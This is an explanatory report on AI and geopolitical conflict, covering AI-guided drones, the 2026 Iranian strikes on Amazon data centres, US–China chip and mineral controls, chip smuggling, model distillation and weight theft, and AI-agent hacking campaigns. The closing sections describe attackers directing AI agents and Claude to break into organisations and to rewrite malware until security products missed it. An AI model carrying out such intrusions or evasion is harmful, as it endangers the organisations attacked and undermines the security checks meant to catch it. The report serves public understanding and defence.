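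The parts for autonomous drones are easy to buy. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets by itself, ran on a commercial Nvidia module of a kind companies put in robots. Export controls aimed at data centres do little to restrict such modules, and a militia needs only a few.

That same month Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and attacked bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Pilots steered the drones remotely, and the service said that AI took over when the signal failed. A state with far less money than a superpower had damaged part of a nuclear force with cheap drones. Russia still had its submarines and missiles, so the attack is consistent with Fearon's argument that nobody can destroy every enemy weapon at once. If a similar attack came during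 a crisis, the government whose bombers were hit might not know who was responsible.

AI-guided drones mainly increase the chance of wars fought with AI between neighbouring states or between a state and an armed group. They make such wars cheaper to start and put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk.

### Attack or defence

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. AI for hacking meets the second condition because it is dual-use. Whether it makes attacking easier than defending depends on who gets the ability first and how fast they can act on it.

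If defenders get a new model six months before attackers do, how much they benefit depends on how quickly they can update their systems. A browser company that sends out fixes within two weeks can find and close many security holes in that time. A water company that replaces its control equipment every 15 years will have replaced about 3 percent of it, so the head start hardly helps it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a while, as the Firefox attacks showed.

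In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell both the models and protection against them, which is a reason to be cautious about their tone, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is similar.

In the long run, defenders may gain the advantage in software. A program has a limited number of serious flaws, and a company that can search its code with the best model before release leaves fewer for others to find, provided it doesn't add new flaws as fast as it removes old ones. After the HAWK result, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI code-breaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world is already moving to new cryptographic algorithms and can test them before relying on them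 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Banks and ministries with older systems will probably take longer.

Defence takes longer in biology. A laboratory can design a vaccine in days, but testing it and making enough for everyone takes months, while the disease spreads. In drone warfare, the advantage keeps shifting between attacker and defender. Jamming favoured the defender until attackers got round it with AI guidance and fibre-optic cables, and Ukraine has since turned to cheap interceptor drones.

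Defences are weakest on old machines that no longer receive fixes. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" leaves organisations exposed.

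## Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Until 2026, nobody had tested in war whether drones could disable a large commercial data centre. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Some of these weapons hit data centres belonging to Amazon, whose cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments.

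### The strikes of 1 March

On 1 March Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. In its first notice, which 404 Media quoted, Amazon said "objects" had hit a building and started a fire. It blamed drones about a day and a half later, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon timed the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, though RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the attack before sunrise.

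Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", each with its own power, cooling and network connections. A customer that keeps copies of its data in several zones can keep operating if one fails. The UAE has three zones, and the drones knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Many databases accept a change only when most of their copies agree, so even a customer with one copy in each zone might be unable to use the surviving copy.

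Three of the UAE's big banks, two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and delivery service, reported disruptions. On 15 September, more than six months later, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline by then as well. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, so the attack did far less lasting damage to the people who relied on the data centres than to the buildings.

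### Later attacks and threats

Iran kept attacking Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Drone activity disrupted them again in late March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. On 31 March Iran threatened American technology companies including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. The next day, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026), missiles started fires at the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which houses Amazon equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* found no independent confirmation.

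A ceasefire in April halted the fighting, but by July the two sides were at war again. On 21 July the Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, according to Aaj News's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). They had already announced in April that the site was "attacked and destroyed", according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*, so their claims are poor evidence of the extent of the damage. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) provides better evidence, citing satellite images that show extensive damage.

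The United States and Israel attacked data centres too. They reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). On 11 March a strike hit the data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, which The Jerusalem Post described as largely responsible for paying Iran's armed forces. A later strike hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supports Iranian work on AI, according to Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.

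These attacks gave Iran a reason to widen its own list of targets. Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) quoted an Iranian military spokesman as saying the strike on Bank Sepah was "forcing our hand". Ten days after the first drone strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of about 30 sites linked to American technology companies and called them "enemy technology infrastructure".

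### What Iran was trying to do

Iran gave different reasons for the attacks at different times. In March its Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's armed forces, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). In April the Guards said they had attacked in retaliation for assassinations. In July they said they were retaliating for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026).

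The March claim about Bahrain is doubtful because the drone landed near the building. The drone may have narrowly missed, or Iran may have aimed it at something else.

There is also no public evidence that American forces used any of the damaged sites. They do use Amazon's cloud, and news organisations reported that they ran Anthropic's Claude on it for intelligence work during the war. But according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the Pentagon requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official allows otherwise. The article suggests that if the Gulf sites had any military role, it was more likely running AI than storing data, because nearby computers respond faster.

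RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites had military users. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt companies that drive the American stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war's effects.

A Georgia Tech researcher argues in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* that Iran may have hit data centres simply because they were easy to hit. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also struck airports and hotels. Only four had hit data centres by early April. This could well explain the first day's strikes, but it is less convincing for July, when Iran used cruise missiles against a site it had named and attacked before.

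### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of war, a building is either civilian, and therefore protected, or a military objective. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that the term "dual-use" has no legal force of its own. A building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

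Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough to meet this test, according to Just Security. The armed forces have to be using the particular building, or be almost certain to use it in future. An attacker in doubt must generally presume the building is civilian. It may not bomb the building to find out what is inside, as Fars said Iran had done. A wish to retaliate doesn't satisfy the test either.

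The test is hard to apply even for an attacker who wants to obey the law. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, and they can move work between sites with little interruption.

Even if American forces had been using one of the buildings, Iran would still have had to show that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel treat the whole of such a building as a military objective, so they would not count damage to a bank's servers inside it as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would. Iran could therefore have defended the attack more easily under the American and Israeli interpretation of the law.

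Nobody counts inconvenience, such as being unable to open a banking app, but deaths at a hospital that lost its systems would count if the attacker could have foreseen them.

Backups make it harder to weigh the military gain from an attack against the civilian harm. If the armed forces keep copies of their data elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so the law permits less civilian harm. But civilians with backups also lose less. An attacker who doesn't know which military and civilian data is backed up can't work out either the gain or the harm.

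The strike on Bank Sepah raises a similar difficulty for the other side. An army needs to pay its soldiers, but payroll supports the fighting only indirectly. Under the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, a target's contribution to military action need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association wanted a close connection between the target and the fighting. Under that stricter standard, the strike would be hard to justify if the data centre only handled pay.

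Armed forces also have a duty to keep their work away from civilian systems where they can. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, wants military and civilian uses kept strictly separate, so that data centres don't become lawful targets. Hickey and colleagues warn that many technology companies may not be able to separate the two. They advise companies to publicise which facilities are civilian, but a thorough list would also help an enemy find the military ones.

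*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how cloud computing could spread a war. If a country at war runs its military software on servers in a neutral country, its enemy has a reason to attack that neutral country.

### What companies, insurers and Gulf states changed

Amazon told customers to move their work out of the damaged regions and began replacing the equipment, but in September it still had no date for reopening. Pure DC, a British data centre company with a damaged site in the UAE, paused all investment in the region. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a huge data centre complex in the UAE, but nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Large property deals often run late, so the war may not be the only reason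 for the delay.

Insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers won't cover certain risks. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. The cooling units and generators are often outdoors, and an attacker can shut down a site by destroying enough of them, without damaging the servers.

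Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has suggested missile defences for data centres in the Middle East. The UAE is considering putting some underground. Burying them would protect the servers but would be slow and expensive, and the sites would still need a way to get rid of heat. The Gulf states remain rich and committed to AI, so they may accept the expense.

### Could an attack stop a large AI project?

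The war was not fought over AI, although American forces used AI in the fighting. None of the damaged sites is known to have been training a frontier model. The strike on Sharif University comes closest to an attack on a rival's AI research, but Iran was never a serious competitor in that field.

The strikes show that a state will bomb commercial data centres and can do so cheaply. Outside estimates put the price of a Shahed drone at about $20,000 to $50,000. If air defences shot down 19 of every 20, each hit would cost the attacker between $400,000 and $1 million, while a large data centre can cost billions.

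Stopping an AI project this way would be harder than damaging a building, because the developer could resume training at its other sites from a saved copy of the model. Suppose a company can spread its training over five equal sites and has 100 days of work left when it loses one. The other four can finish in 125 days. If the company had only two sites, the remaining one would need 200 days. An attacker seeking a long delay would have to hit most of the sites at about the same time, as Iran did with Amazon's zones in the UAE.

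However, a frontier developer would probably find it harder to move than Amazon's customers did. A bank needs only a small part of another data centre, whereas a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that can work closely together. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that lost its main site might have to wait for new chips or take some from paying customers, and even a short wait could lose it the lead in a close race.

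Iran's circumstances were also unusual. It was already under bombardment, so hitting a data centre added little to the risks it faced. Its targets were in nearby countries without nuclear weapons. Distance gives less protection than it used to, as Ukraine showed when it smuggled drones to air bases deep inside Russia, but a peacetime strike on China's data centres, which some American analysts want officials to study, could still start a war with a nuclear power.

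The exchange of strikes is discouraging for supporters of MAIM, who hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from racing. The reported bombing of data centres in Tehran did not stop Iran from attacking Bahrain again. This fits Karl Mueller's argument that retaliation in kind does little to deter the side that is behind, since Iran had far fewer valuable data centres to lose than its enemies. The exchange is limited evidence, however, because both sides had many other reasons to keep fighting.

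The danger to frontier AI would grow if companies trained their models in the Gulf. The UAE complex is designed for five gigawatts, so OpenAI's one-fifth share would put a gigawatt within range of Iranian drones. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American data centres under construction in the region if the United States resumed its strikes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, Rezaei predicted an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. No such crisis followed the earlier attacks, and Amazon's cloud revenue reached a record in the quarter after the March strikes. But those attacks hit ordinary cloud sites, and losing a finished five-gigawatt complex would be much worse.

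## Trade restrictions, smuggling and theft of AI technology

Iran used drones and missiles against American data centres, but the United States and China have so far fought over AI mainly with export controls. The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips, and China restricts minerals that American manufacturers need. Neither government can fully enforce its rules, which makes smuggling possible. Both also worry about spies and about companies that copy their rivals' models.

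### Moves and countermoves since 2022

American export controls on advanced chips began in October 2022 and have expanded "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China has responded to several of them by restricting mineral exports, and both governments have sometimes loosened their controls.

| Date | United States | China |
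|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | |
| August 2023 | | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to chips Nvidia had designed to stay just inside them | |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States a day later |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
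| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Restricts five more rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October measures for a year |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

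Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into powerful magnets. China's controls of October 2025 borrowed an American method by covering products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover some chips made abroad with American technology (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). The October controls are on hold, but exporters still need a licence for the seven metals China restricted in April 2025.

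The H200 episode shows how quickly policy can reverse. Under a deal between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was holding up the sales. In August it let in a limited number but required each buyer to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales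 to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that the company had then stopped shipping them.

### Why each side can hurt the other

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and only a few American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the machines needed to manufacture them. China cannot buy equivalents elsewhere, but it refines over 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which gives it an advantage of its own.

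A country can depend heavily on minerals it spends little on. In 2024 the United States imported about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals, a small fraction of what Nvidia earned from China in one quarter. Yet in May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it could not get enough rare-earth magnets. Missiles also need these magnets. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors and optical systems, and antimony has some military uses, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

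A chip embargo makes a country fall behind gradually, while a mineral embargo stops factories within weeks once they run out of magnets. Missiles already in storage would still work, so a mineral embargo would do the most military damage during a war, when the United States had to replace the missiles it had fired.

China and the United States are each trying to end their dependence on the other. China supports chipmakers such as Huawei, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. New mines, refineries and chip factories take years to build, so for now each country can still seriously harm the other by restricting exports.

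### The position in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, a new American rule closed what many lawmakers considered the largest gap in the export controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the limits on shipping chips to China did not prevent. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million on an official scale of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

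In a press release, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Models that treat the United States as a single player leave out this kind of disagreement.

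China vowed to retaliate against such curbs. But on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, it was reported to have extended its suspension of the limits on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, and that analysts thought Beijing liked a truce that left everything unsettled.

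### Smuggled servers

The largest known smuggling case involves employees of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The alleged scheme worked like this, according to U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*:

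1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and pretended that it would use them itself.
2. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through Taiwan.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The conspirators put thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work, in warehouses for inspectors to find. Cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the fakes.

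The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. At roughly $300,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 13,600 chips. The full $2.5 billion would have bought about 67,000 chips, not far short of the 81,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's site at Horinger. The $2.5 billion is also slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the third quarter of 2026.

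Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the manager is a fugitive. Super Micro says that their actions broke its rules and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

On 8 December prosecutors charged a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, whose companies include one that develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. They accuse him of buying servers for Megaspeed and for Chinese customers, some with military ties, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Its former head, Alice Huang, had an affair with Jensen Huang, and American intelligence believes she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned in November after this was revealed,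 but Nvidia's board reinstated him within two weeks. Prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing in this case, and the attorney general said there was no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

In a smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty. Officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The smugglers dealt in H100 and H200 chips. The department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

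The people charged in these cases are businesspeople rather than officials, and prosecutors say the motive was money. They used the methods of ordinary organised crime, such as front companies, forged papers and fake goods. A government can benefit from smuggling without ordering it. Smuggling may make the controls easier to tolerate, as the leaks in CoCom did. But each exposed scheme gives Washington a reason to tighten the rules, as the Megaspeed scandal did, and to extend them to countries that are not involved in the dispute.

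### How distillation works

A company that can't buy enough chips can save some of the work of training by learning from a rival's model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". The usual steps are:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as programming, and writes thousands or millions of questions that exercise it.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
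3. It throws away bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce each next word of the teacher's answer.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes itself, and training then rewards the answers with high grades.

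DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how well smaller models can learn from a larger model's output. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters then solved 73 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition test. A model of the same size that had learned by trial and error, at much greater expense, solved 47 percent. Developers using this method still need chips to train the smaller model, and it learns only what they thought to ask the larger one about.

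### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was disguising where its requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Skills it allegedly wanted |
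|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic said that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it supports tighter chip controls and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them.

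The three accusations should be considered separately because the numbers of exchanges differ so much. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its small models in 2025, so they probably contributed little to its success. MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used, and could have improved a model a good deal.

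None of the three companies replied immediately to reporters' questions. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained some text by OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible because such text is common online, but it doesn't address what Anthropic alleged five months later.

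In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold those responsible to account. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

### Is distillation theft?

Developers routinely distil their own models, so the objection is to distilling another developer's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Opening accounts under false names to evade a ban is deceptive, however the law classifies the copying.

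It is harder to justify calling the copying theft. Nobody takes the weights, and the company still has its model afterwards. Copyright may not protect the model's answers, because American law generally requires a human author. A trade secret claim is awkward because the company sells the supposedly secret answers to any customer. Critics also point out that AI companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

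The companies can fairly reply that a rival who copies the results of expensive research avoids most of its cost, and that few investors would fund the research if such copying became normal. This is a strong argument for new rules, but it doesn't show that distillation breaks existing ones. Whether distillation is called theft matters for the rivalry between states, because a government that considers it theft will feel entitled to punish it with sanctions, which the other side may see as an excuse to hold back a competitor.

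### Spies and stolen weights

The clearest proven case of AI espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in its data centres. He pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. While he was in China, a colleague sometimes scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

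In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The evidence included a promise to help China reach an international level of computing power, which Ding made when applying to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government. He looks more like an entrepreneur seeking state money than an agent following orders. Ordinary counter-intelligence might miss such a person because there may be no handler to detect.

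Much less is known about attempts to steal model weights. Meta's first Llama model spread across the internet in 2023 after someone who had received it for research leaked it. The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, though a competent thief would leave little public evidence.

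Companies worry about theft partly because even a large model can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes nearly 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. RAND warned in a 2024 study that no developer could yet keep out the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would take years and probably government help.

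A government that stole a rival's model would still need enough chips to use it widely, so export controls on chips would keep some of their effect.

### Why Taiwan matters

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Few other factories could take over the work, and new ones take years to build and need skilled staff. A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could therefore cut off American AI companies' supply of new chips.

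China has considered Taiwan part of its territory since long before anyone made chips there. It also depends on the island's factories for many of the chips in its exports. Some advanced chips have reached China from TSMC despite the controls. A 2025 study for CSIS reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor parts made by TSMC through other companies that ordered them on its behalf.

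Some Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war that stopped it would hurt everyone, including China. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. This deterrent weakens as the great powers rely less on Taiwan. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, which protects American companies but also gives the United States less reason to defend the island. China would lose less in a war if Huawei could make the chips it needs.

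The two governments also discuss Taiwan when they discuss trade. At the November summit Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship. Either government could therefore offer concessions on chips or minerals in exchange for concessions on Taiwan, though neither has announced such a bargain.

### Does economic conflict lead to war or replace it?

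The argument that the United States and China will avoid war over AI is that both would lose too much. Four years of trade restrictions have brought no fighting, and the most severe exchange, in the autumn of 2025, ended in a truce within weeks. Restrictions let each government show its anger and do some damage without using military force, and unlike an attack, they can be reversed in a day.

The opposing argument is that losing access to something vital creates a deadline to act, as the American oil embargo did for Japan in 1941. China's refusal of most H200s suggests that its leaders don't yet feel this pressure, since a desperate buyer would have taken all the chips it could get. They might feel it more if the United States stopped chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad while American AI kept improving.

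The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the two arguments in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace while leaders expect trade to continue, and becomes dangerous when they expect it to stop. On that view, how long each side expects to keep getting supplies matters more than how much it buys today. Extending a truce two months at a time keeps trade going but gives neither government much reason to expect it to last.

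The attempts to become self-sufficient could also upset the balance if one country finishes first. Suppose the United States needs five years to replace Chinese rare earths and China needs ten to replace American chip technology. For the last five of those years, only China would be dependent, and the United States could tighten its controls with little fear of retaliation. China's leaders could foresee this and would have a reason to restrict mineral exports, or do something worse, while the United States still needed them. If China were on course to finish first, American leaders would have the same reason to act early.

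## AI in crime and state-backed hacking

Hackers, like chip smugglers, may work for money, for a government or for both. By late 2026, many of them used AI agents to do most of the work of a break-in. This lets fewer people attack more targets and can make it harder to tell government spies from criminals.

### Attacks by AI agents in late 2026

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of largely automated attacks on governments, police forces and essential services around the world since at least October. The "super intelligence" in the title means ordinary AI. Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order tells agencies to use the term.

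The attackers use programs that officials call agentic offensive frameworks. A person sets a goal, and the program divides it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose the next step, often against many targets at once. The best known is ARTEX, which came out in July as a free tool for organisations to test their own defences. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), 8,427 ARTEX control pages were exposed on the internet, including some that belong to researchers, and 7,596 of the total first appeared after the removal.

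| Reported by | Suspected attackers | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 customers' cloud systems | In several attacks, high-level access in under three hours |
| CrowdStrike, October | Vapor Panda, a group based in China | More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Malware planted at nine |
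| Google, November | Unnamed Russian speakers | French media, entertainment and education websites | Break-ins with no human involved at any stage |
| Swiss government, November | Unknown | Five organisations, three of them running critical infrastructure | Four break-ins, no major disruption |

The Swiss attackers' success rate looks far higher than Vapor Panda's, but the two can't be compared directly because CrowdStrike counted everyone Vapor Panda targeted, while the Swiss count relies on victims' own reports. An organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that all five reports arrived within days of each other.

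The most automated case is one reported by Google. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security fixes in widely used software, identified the flaw each one repaired, and attacked machines that had not yet installed the fix. In most of the other documented campaigns, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

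### Spies, students and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking hackers used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's findings fit public reports that tie the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Their AI agents also checked the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products couldn't detect it.

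Another group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's AI agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Some of the material it collected matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic did not identify a government employer. The students may have been working as contractors or building a portfolio.

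A third case involved a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. A European government that saw only the list of victims might reasonably have suspected Russia.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Much of the debate about AI hacking stems from Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic described the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a "handful" of break-ins.

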